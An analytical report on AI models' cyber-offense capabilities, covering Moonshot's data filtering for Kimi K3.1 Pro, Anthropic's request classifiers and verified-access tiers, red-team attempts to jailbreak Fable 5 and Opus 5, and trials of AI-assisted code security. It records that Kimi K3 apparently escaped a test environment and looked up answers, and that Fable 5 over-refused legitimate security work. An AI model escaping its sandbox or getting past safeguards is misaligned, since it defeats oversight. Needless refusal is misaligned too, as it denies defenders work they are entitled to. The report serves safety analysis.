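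The word "explicitly" matters because a model can get plenty of security practice without anyone setting out to teach it. Large collections of code and programming tasks contain security material unless somebody removes it. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, takes the statement to mean that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, which is a stronger claim. A proper test would train one model twice, with and without the security material, and measure how well each version exploits, finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Moonshot AI has published part of such a test. The other public evidence is weaker because it compares models that differ in several ways at once.

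### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much more training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

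Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its reinforcement learning, since somebody had to choose those tasks and decide what to reward. The case shows how a company could honestly say it never set out to teach hacking even though its model practised security tasks during training. It is unclear whether this also happened with Mythos Preview.

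Moonshot then compared the released model with a saved version that it had trained without the removal. It used its own unpublished test, which is based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The test leaves the standard defences on. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores in the middle column below.

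| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks. (It could have 42, but only if all four models solved an even number.) In that case, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise from seven tasks to 17 could not plausibly be due to chance. Moonshot's comparison is therefore good evidence that most of the gain remained after the removal, but weak evidence that the removal had any effect. Even if the true effect were twice as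 large as the measured one, about two thirds of the gain would remain.

Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect, because a model that has become less reliable can still succeed once in three tries. If every task were equally hard, the scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 43% with the removal, 54% without it, and 13% for Kimi K3. The removal would then have undone more than a quarter of the gain. Public exploits could also have narrowed the gap, because Moonshot's test uses disclosed flaws and a model that finds a published attack online needs less skill of its own. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a different test's closed environment in August and looked up the answers on the internet.

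The removal also seems not to have changed Kimi K3's original pre-training, so both versions of the new model started with Kimi K3's existing security knowledge, which was enough to solve a third of the tasks. A developer who filtered the data from the beginning might get a larger effect, but would have to sort trillions of tokens, and much of the material that teaches a model about memory errors also teaches it to write and debug ordinary C programs.

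Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further on the material that Moonshot left out. The unfiltered version solved two more tasks on this test, which is a rough estimate of what that training could restore. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much training it would take. Only Moonshot can repeat the comparison or try it on a larger test, because outside researchers don't have access to the unfiltered weights.

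Kimi K3.1 Pro, the filtered model, is still a capable attacker. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in tests on three simulated networks, and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results. On a network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. In a harder version, where the attacker started outside the network without a password, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that Kimi K3.1 Pro was weaker. AISI did not test exploit development, so filtering may have hurt that skill more than network attacks.

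### The distillation explanation for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on tests of exploitation. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain this. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so Claude's answers would include a lot of programming but very few exploits. A model trained on them could match Claude at general work and still be poor at exploitation. If this happened, Kimi K3 is an accidental example of withheld cyber training.

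The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further with the security data removed, and its score on the company's exploitation test rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. If Kimi K3 had been weak mainly because it had seen too few exploits, it should not have improved so much without them. This isn't conclusive, since the evidence of Kimi K3's weakness comes largely from ExploitBench, a different test.

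Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap less to missing security knowledge than to weaker reliability and efficiency, which are needed to sustain a long operation and recover from setbacks. This explanation fits the later improvement better, because the additional reinforcement learning also strengthened the model on long programming tasks, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. However, its score on the company's own test of these tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%.

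### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Anthropic thinks the model's security skills probably come from general gains. The company compared it with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, a June model from the more capable Mythos line. All scores below come from tests with safeguards off.

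| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model found a flaw (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| OSS-Fuzz: number of full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full exploit (%) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| ExploitBench: number of full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

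Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is named after the Google service its programs come from. It has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw without hints and then exploit it as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the browser's JavaScript engine and must develop one of them into an exploit that copies a secret file.

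Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities and clearly worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results suggest the same, but they include only 17 full exploits, four by Opus 5 and 13 by Mythos 5. If the models were equally good at exploitation, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in 20. The models may also have nearly tied on discovery because both found almost everything that can be found within the limits of the test, in which case a harder test might show a difference.

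The Firefox result is much firmer because it comes from 250 attempts per model. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. The model starts with the crashes, so the test can't measure how well it would have found them. Anthropic therefore seems mistaken to read the result as further evidence that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The result does show that Opus 5 usually gets some control of the program but often fails to complete the attack.

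Opus 5 produced 69% fewer full exploits than Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, but only 25% fewer on ExploitBench. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. Opus 5 was therefore weaker than Mythos 5 at the hardest exploitation tasks, but not at every kind of attack.

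The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 does not establish that withholding cyber training produces a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly. It would support that conclusion only if Mythos 5 had cyber training and otherwise resembled Opus 5, and it is unclear whether Mythos 5 had any. If Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview also applies to Mythos 5, then neither model had explicit cyber training, and the difference between them must have some other cause.

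Model size is an obvious possible explanation. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's lead over the trend in Claude models to its greater size. General programming skill is a less likely cause, because Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests. But a larger model might be better at keeping track of the details of a program's memory, or at carrying out a long attack, in ways those tests don't measure.

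The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is the best evidence from Anthropic's own models that general training improves exploitation. Without specific cyber training, Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many programs as Opus 4.8, and its rate of full exploits on the Firefox test was about six times as high. On ExploitBench, it produced 99 full exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 may have started from an artificially low level, because Anthropic had tried to hold back the cyber abilities of the model before it.

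### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce cyber abilities

Anthropic released that earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, shortly after it announced Mythos Preview. During training, the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them relative to its other skills. The announcement does not describe the method, which could have involved leaving out data, as Moonshot did, or training the model away from some kinds of work.

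Mowshowitz gives the results from Anthropic's system card:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (%) | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| CyberGym (%) | 74 | 73 | 83 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits (%) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 72 |

Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming, but these cyber scores hardly changed. That could be because an attempt to hold back cyber abilities succeeded, or because the tests could not show much improvement. Cybench and CyberGym scores were already close to their practical maximum, and both models completed so few full Firefox exploits that their scores amount to two and three successes if Anthropic ran 250 attempts, as it did for Opus 5. Partial success on the Firefox test had more room to change, and it rose from 22.8% to 45.2%, so by that measure the model's ability to attack software still grew.

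Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 solved only about half as many cases as Opus 4.6 and often gave up early, even though Anthropic had lifted its safeguards for the researchers. It may have been worse at judging flaws, or training may have made it more likely to give up. A tendency to give up would be easier for an attacker to overcome than a lack of skill, perhaps by telling the model to continue.

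Restarting each abandoned attempt with an instruction to keep going could show whether Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym because it gave up sooner or because it knew less. GPT-5.5 got further on ExploitBench when Lee and Brumley prompted it this way. If the same prompting let Opus 4.7 catch up with Opus 4.6, its lower score would mostly reflect a lack of persistence.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests with safeguards off, and about the same with them on. A tester who had only the public version would have missed the improvement.

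Whatever Anthropic did to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities did not hold the Opus line back for long. On the Firefox test, the rate of full exploits rose from 0.8% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 52.4% for Opus 5 in July, still below the 72% that Mythos Preview achieved in April. The reduction may have delayed these abilities by some months, but without a normally trained Opus 4.7 for comparison, nobody can separate its effect from that of the size difference between the Opus and Mythos models.

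### Models that developers train for security

Some developers deliberately add cyber training, as Alibaba did with XekRung. Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to scan continuously for vulnerabilities at low cost. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Microsoft trained the model on decades of internal security data and uses reinforcement learning to improve detection as new vulnerabilities and exploits appear. The model handles 90% of routine scanning tasks, and Microsoft sends the remaining 10%, which are exceptionally complex, to GPT-5.4.

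The 90% is a share of the work, not a test score, so it doesn't measure what the cyber training added. Microsoft uses special training to lower the cost of common tasks and a general-purpose model for the hardest ones. This division of labour suggests that cyber training can let a small model do work that would otherwise need a larger one, but does not replace the larger model's general ability.

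SecCoderX's small detector was slightly better than GPT-4.1 at recognising vulnerable code, but small models given extra training in ordinary software engineering could reproduce hardly any of the flaws in CyberGym. General programming training therefore doesn't produce hacking skill in models of every size. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview may be right for the most capable models and wrong for small ones. If so, withholding cyber training would limit hacking skill more in smaller models.

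Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro also had cyber training, although the company did not design it as a security product. It is the only case here with a closely matched model for comparison, and it solved just two more tasks than that model. A developer that concentrated on exploitation would presumably gain more, because security tasks were a small part of the very broad mixture in Moonshot's data, and the company did not choose them to make the model as dangerous as possible.

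### Whether exploitation can be held back

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that offensive and defensive abilities cannot be separated. Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both became much better at exploitation without specific cyber training, or with the security data removed. A plausible reason is that writing an exploit takes skills that customers want in a coding model: reading unfamiliar code, running the program under a debugger, forming and testing a guess about what went wrong, and continuing for hours when the guess fails. Developers can remove descriptions of attacks from the training data, but they cannot remove these skills, which let a model work out an attack for itself.

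A model's cyber abilities do not always rise and fall together. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws at the same rate in OSS-Fuzz but differed threefold in full exploits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar repair scores but differed more than threefold on ExploitGym. These differences may come from size, persistence or other features that nobody selected for their effect on security, so they do not show that a developer can choose how much of each ability a model gets.

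It would be very useful if developers could withhold a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities but keep its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was less concerned about Mythos Preview's skill at finding complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Governments have begun to draw a similar line. AsiaOne reports that draft Chinese export controls would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware but only restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities.

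Opus 5 is the closest example of such a model, though not a very close one. It produced a full exploit in more than half of its attempts on the Firefox test. It looks restrained only compared with Mythos 5. Three months earlier, the same result would have put it far ahead of every other Opus model. A limit set relative to the leading model also becomes weaker as that model improves.

Moonshot's policy has the same weakness, because it defines an acceptable level of danger by what other models can already do. Maier reports Moonshot's claim that closed models released three or more months earlier still outperform Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule prevents a company from releasing a model more dangerous than any existing one, but allows open-weight models to become steadily more dangerous as long as closed ones do so first. It also treats a closed model behind safeguards as equivalent to one that anybody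 can download and modify. The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is more favourable to Moonshot, because that model is also open-weight and solved one more task than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. An attacker therefore gained little from the new release, at least on tasks like these.

### What withholding costs defenders

Withholding cyber training could also hurt defenders, who use the same abilities. One reason Moonshot gives for publishing model weights is that they help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely receive a security review. This is also a reason to keep security data in the models' training, because a team auditing an old program needs a model that can recognise vulnerabilities. A model that can't confirm flaws by exploiting them may also raise more false alarms.

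Withholding cyber training also limits a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company can lift a safeguard for a hospital or a power company that needs help, but it can't switch on a skill that the model never learned. Withholding is more useful for open-weight models. Users can remove safeguards after they download the model, so leaving security data out of training is one of the few protections that remain, though an attacker can undo it with extra training. Withholding therefore makes more sense for companies like Moonshot than for Anthropic, provided it works better than it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

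Withholding cyber training seems to do little harm to a model's ability to write secure code. Opus 5, which had no specific cyber training, ranked second to Fable 5.1 on Endor Labs' corrected September leaderboard. Many of the defences that secure code needs are ordinary good programming practices, such as checking that a user has logged in before showing a file. A model can learn these from well-written software without studying attacks.

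Withholding cyber training may make a model worse at finding and repairing flaws. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On CWE-bench, where an agent must find and repair a flaw without being told where it is, Kimi scored about 20 points lower than either model. Removing security data could produce this result, since it would take away knowledge that a defender needs but leave general programming ability intact.

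Kimi may instead be worse at this kind of work than you would expect from its general scores. GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, did even worse on CWE-bench, and there is no evidence that its developer removed security data. The Terminal-Bench comparison also comes from Moonshot, which ran Kimi at its highest reasoning setting and took some of the competitors' scores from elsewhere.

Moonshot could measure how filtering affected the model's ability to repair vulnerabilities by running the filtered and unfiltered versions on the 100 public tasks of CWE-bench. Filtering reduced the model's successes on the company's exploitation test by about a tenth. If it reduced successful repairs by a larger share, Moonshot would have done more harm to defenders than to attackers.

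## How developers separate defensive from offensive requests

Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill at exploitation after Moonshot removed security data from its training, so developers can't rely on training choices alone. They also try to control which requests a released model answers. To do this, they have to judge whether a request comes from a defender or an attacker, often from the request alone.

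A thief and the owner of the file server in the first section might ask for the same exploit. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Developers can't confirm either from the request alone, because the thief could claim to be the owner.

### Where developers draw the line

In April 2026, Anthropic sorted security requests into three classes, according to *Section 3*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

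- **Prohibited** uses help attackers far more than defenders. An example is writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.
- **High-risk dual use** has some harmless purposes but could do serious damage. An example is developing an exploit.
- **Dual use** is often harmless but has some potential for harm. An example is looking for vulnerabilities.

In July, Anthropic added a benign class, which includes secure coding and repairing known flaws. It also divided searches for vulnerabilities by difficulty. Its public model at the time, Claude Fable 5, was allowed to look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but Anthropic wanted to block searches for flaws that usually only top experts would find. This principle makes sense because blocking a search protects nobody if any rival model can do it. But it is hard to apply, because nobody knows how well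 hidden a flaw is until it has been found.

Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for Claude Opus 5. It lets anyone use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. It also blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (trying to break into a system, normally with the owner's permission). In September, Anthropic allowed source-code searches on Fable 5.1 too.

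Anthropic reasons that programmers have the source code of their own software, while someone who has only the compiled program is more often an attacker. This distinction works better for a company's private software than for open-source software, whose code attackers can also read. It also prevents a hospital from using the public model to check a program it bought without source code.

OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on 30 April OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids generating malware and phishing messages and allows exceptions on educational or scientific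 grounds, but does not sort security tasks by risk.

### How the safeguards work

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and add separate classifiers that check the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, including attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

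When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, most of Anthropic's products send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which is much weaker at exploitation. If the request was harmless, the customer still gets an answer, though probably a worse one. Anthropic reports that the classifiers consistently flagged requests in all its tests of cyber ability, and concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8.

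Anthropic can make a classifier stricter by widening what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks in order to catch more harmful ones. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because most requests are harmless, even a classifier with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 out of a hypothetical 100,000 security requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so 98% of its blocks would be mistakes.

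### Verified access

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by checking who the user is. The public Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, which also cover recent Opus and Sonnet models.

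| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

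Applicants for Anthropic's Defense Access tier must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they protect their accounts. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of relevant work, which for a testing firm can be a recent credit for reporting a CVE. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. In every tier, Anthropic bans some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and by default keeps users' data to monitor for misuse.

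These rules leave some defenders out. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, so they can use the model to confirm a flaw but not to develop a full exploit. Security firms need separate approval to do work for clients. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the model's abilities on. Verification doesn't guarantee that users attack only their own systems, but it makes those who attack other systems easier to identify.

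### Harmful requests that get through

In early June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that the company had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos, and knew of no other developer that had. About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

In launch tests, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Anthropic said this result came mostly from simpler tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) and that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards after five days of work.

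Within about a week of the launch, a jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Fable 5 went offline. The launch tests had given little sign that such a serious problem would appear so quickly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block others.

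Anthropic's contractors have since tested two more models:

| Tester | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Completed one task in about 100 hours | Got no working exploit from the model alone in about 74 hours |
| 10a Labs | Completed no tasks in about 16 hours | Got nothing usable in an attack from more than 6,700 prompts |
| Gray Swan | Completed no tasks with 150 automated attempts at each | Got useful answers to two of 200 queries, and no working exploits in 24 other scenarios |

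These results suggest that getting harmful help from the public models takes considerable skill and effort. But a well-organised criminal group could spend far more than 100 hours, and Anthropic chose the testers and many of the tasks.

Fable 5.1's classifiers also flagged every example in Anthropic's own collection of harmful requests, so the collection can no longer reveal their remaining weaknesses. Anthropic's separate test of vulnerability searches uses real conversations that the company's monitoring probes picked out, which means it leaves out any that the probes missed.

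The ExploitGym experiment provides useful outside evidence about OpenAI's filters. The filters kept GPT-5.5 from making any progress towards an exploit, although the researchers did not try to evade them.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that it rejected anything even indirectly related to security, including requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code could get a user moved to the weaker model. Сизов (2026) relays both complaints in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. The complaints don't establish how common the problem was, but Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate work would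 be affected.

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to the weaker model. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower. But most sessions presumably don't involve security, so someone who works on security all day could be blocked in far more than 5% of their sessions.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Kelly quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 60% fewer interventions per session of its coding tool, Claude Code, than with Fable 5. Much of the reduction could come from a change in the rules rather than more accurate classifiers, because both newer models allow searches of source code that Fable 5 often blocked. An increase in missed attacks seems unlikely to explain much of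 it, because Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many of Anthropic's harmful examples as Fable 5's did.

Anthropic also sampled security conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, and Opus 5 blocked the fewest. This is more direct evidence that they make fewer mistakes, but the language model couldn't verify who was asking, and the sample leaves out defenders who had already stopped using Claude for security work.

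The Opus 5 system card reports a much lower refusal rate of 0.09% on a set of sensitive but harmless requests. The requests covered 16 policy areas and Anthropic ran the test without its classifiers, so the figure measures only the model's trained refusals, not how often security workers get blocked.

Anthropic's lists don't always match what happens in practice. In July it classed reverse engineering of malware (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) as benign, but in October it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised affected professionals to apply for verified access. It also warns approved users that they may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

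Few independent measurements of refusal rates exist. BountyBench recorded rates of more than 10% for OpenAI's Codex, but it tested 2025 models, which are now old. CWE-bench would suit a new measurement because all of its tasks are repairs. Researchers could count the refusals in its public records, then repeat the test with verified access to see how many of the blocked repairs the models could have completed.

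### The dispute over exploit writing

Blocking exploit writing hinders security teams, which use exploits to decide what to repair first and to test patches. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, a security company, joined Anthropic's verified access scheme in August to examine exploitability. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 as an example of the wider dilemma that the same tools help defenders and attackers.

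The case for restricting exploit writing is that a model that writes exploits gives attackers a skill many of them lack. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch. If a model can do this automatically, people with little expertise can attack everyone who has not yet installed the patch, and users have less time to install it. Searching for flaws carries less of this risk because an attacker still has to turn each finding into an attack.

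Letting everyone find and repair flaws but requiring verification for exploits seems a reasonable compromise. An owner can usually repair a flaw without a full exploit, though without one it may be harder to decide which flaws are urgent. The compromise depends on quick and fair verification, but Anthropic says that high demand is making reviews for Red Team Access take longer than its two-week target. Independent researchers are worst off because they can't apply for that tier at all. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another form of help for some defenders, $35 million in credits for organisations that work on open-source security.

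### Open-weight models

Classifiers, fallbacks and identity checks work because the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these safeguards and can remove its trained refusals with further training. The released version of Kimi K3 attempted attacks even without such training.

Moonshot argues for releasing weights anyway because stronger closed models have already been public for some months, so a new open model adds little danger. The company also claims that the release benefits defenders. That benefit would extend to researchers and firms that don't qualify for verified access.

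The argument about timing is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, and everyone else could use Fable 5 only with its safeguards. From November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. For attacks of that kind, restricting Mythos 5 gave defenders a head start of about five months. That helps companies that find and patch their flaws quickly, but does little for a hospital whose old system nobody updates.

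As open-weight models catch up, blocking a request on a closed model protects people less, because an attacker can use an open one instead, but defenders still lose time to every mistaken block. Developers therefore have good reason to relax the restrictions on an ability once open models can match it. Anthropic's rule for vulnerability searches on Fable 5 already allowed the model to find whatever other widely available models could find.

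## Studies of programmers and of AI-written code in use

Benchmarks measure the code a model writes, but in practice people decide what to ask for, edit the answer and choose whether to ship it. Researchers have studied how people affect the result by running trials in which some programmers get an AI assistant and others don't, and by examining code in public projects.

### Two trials from 2022

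Two early trials tested assistants built on OpenAI's Codex models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) recruited 47 people, mostly students. They gave 33 an assistant, and everybody could search the web. Participants had two hours for five short tasks, including one similar to the file server problem, in which the code had to open a file at a given path but refuse anything outside one directory. The table shows the percentage of each group whose answer was secure.

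| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message | Python | 3 | 21 |
| Open files from one directory only | Python | 12 | 29 |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36 | 50 |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21 | 14 |

On the directory task, the assistant's code often checked that the path began with the right directory without first resolving "..". On the database task, 36% of the people with an assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without one.

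The group without an assistant had only 14 members, so the 7% figure represents one person. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The assistant probably did make code less secure on these tasks, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

People with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Within this group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the directory task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure answers. Trust may have made people careless, but people who know little about security would probably both trust the assistant more and write worse code.

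Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C by completing 11 functions. Half of them had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Three researchers read every submission without knowing which group it came from. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe weaknesses with the assistant and 2.09 without, but the group with the assistant had slightly fewer per line of code.

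Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the assistant raised the rate of severe bugs by no more than 10%, but the evidence for this limit is weak. The result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but not for those that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). In the group with the assistant, the students themselves wrote 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own work.

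The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. The security of a database command or a file path depends on one or two decisions, so an assistant that suggests a bad default can make the code insecure. A linked list in C has dozens of places for small memory errors, and students make these errors even without an assistant. The C task in the trial by Perry and colleagues also showed no clear harm from using an assistant.

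Both trials are now history. The assistants completed lines and short functions, whereas a current agent writes a whole application and runs it.

### Trials published in 2026

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional developers. Each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other, which was harder, was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without AI.

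Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task. For example, no program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name. Because everyone failed, the trial could hardly show whether the assistant made security better or worse.

Participants in the trial knew that their code would be judged on security, but only two deliberately raised the subject with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the conversations and added one request in each to review the code against security best practices. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 programs that used an outdated encryption protocol or didn't specify one, and added 42% of the missing name checks. It did not properly fix any of the flaws in the Gmail task. General security reminders had a similar partial effect in the benchmarks.

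Jost, Horstmann and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026). They hired 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a web application where users log in and keep a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The table gives the percentage of working solutions with each flaw.

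| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4 | 17.1 | 20 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| Poor checking of input | 83 | 90 | 78 |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site can send requests in a user's name) | 96 | 93 | 96 |

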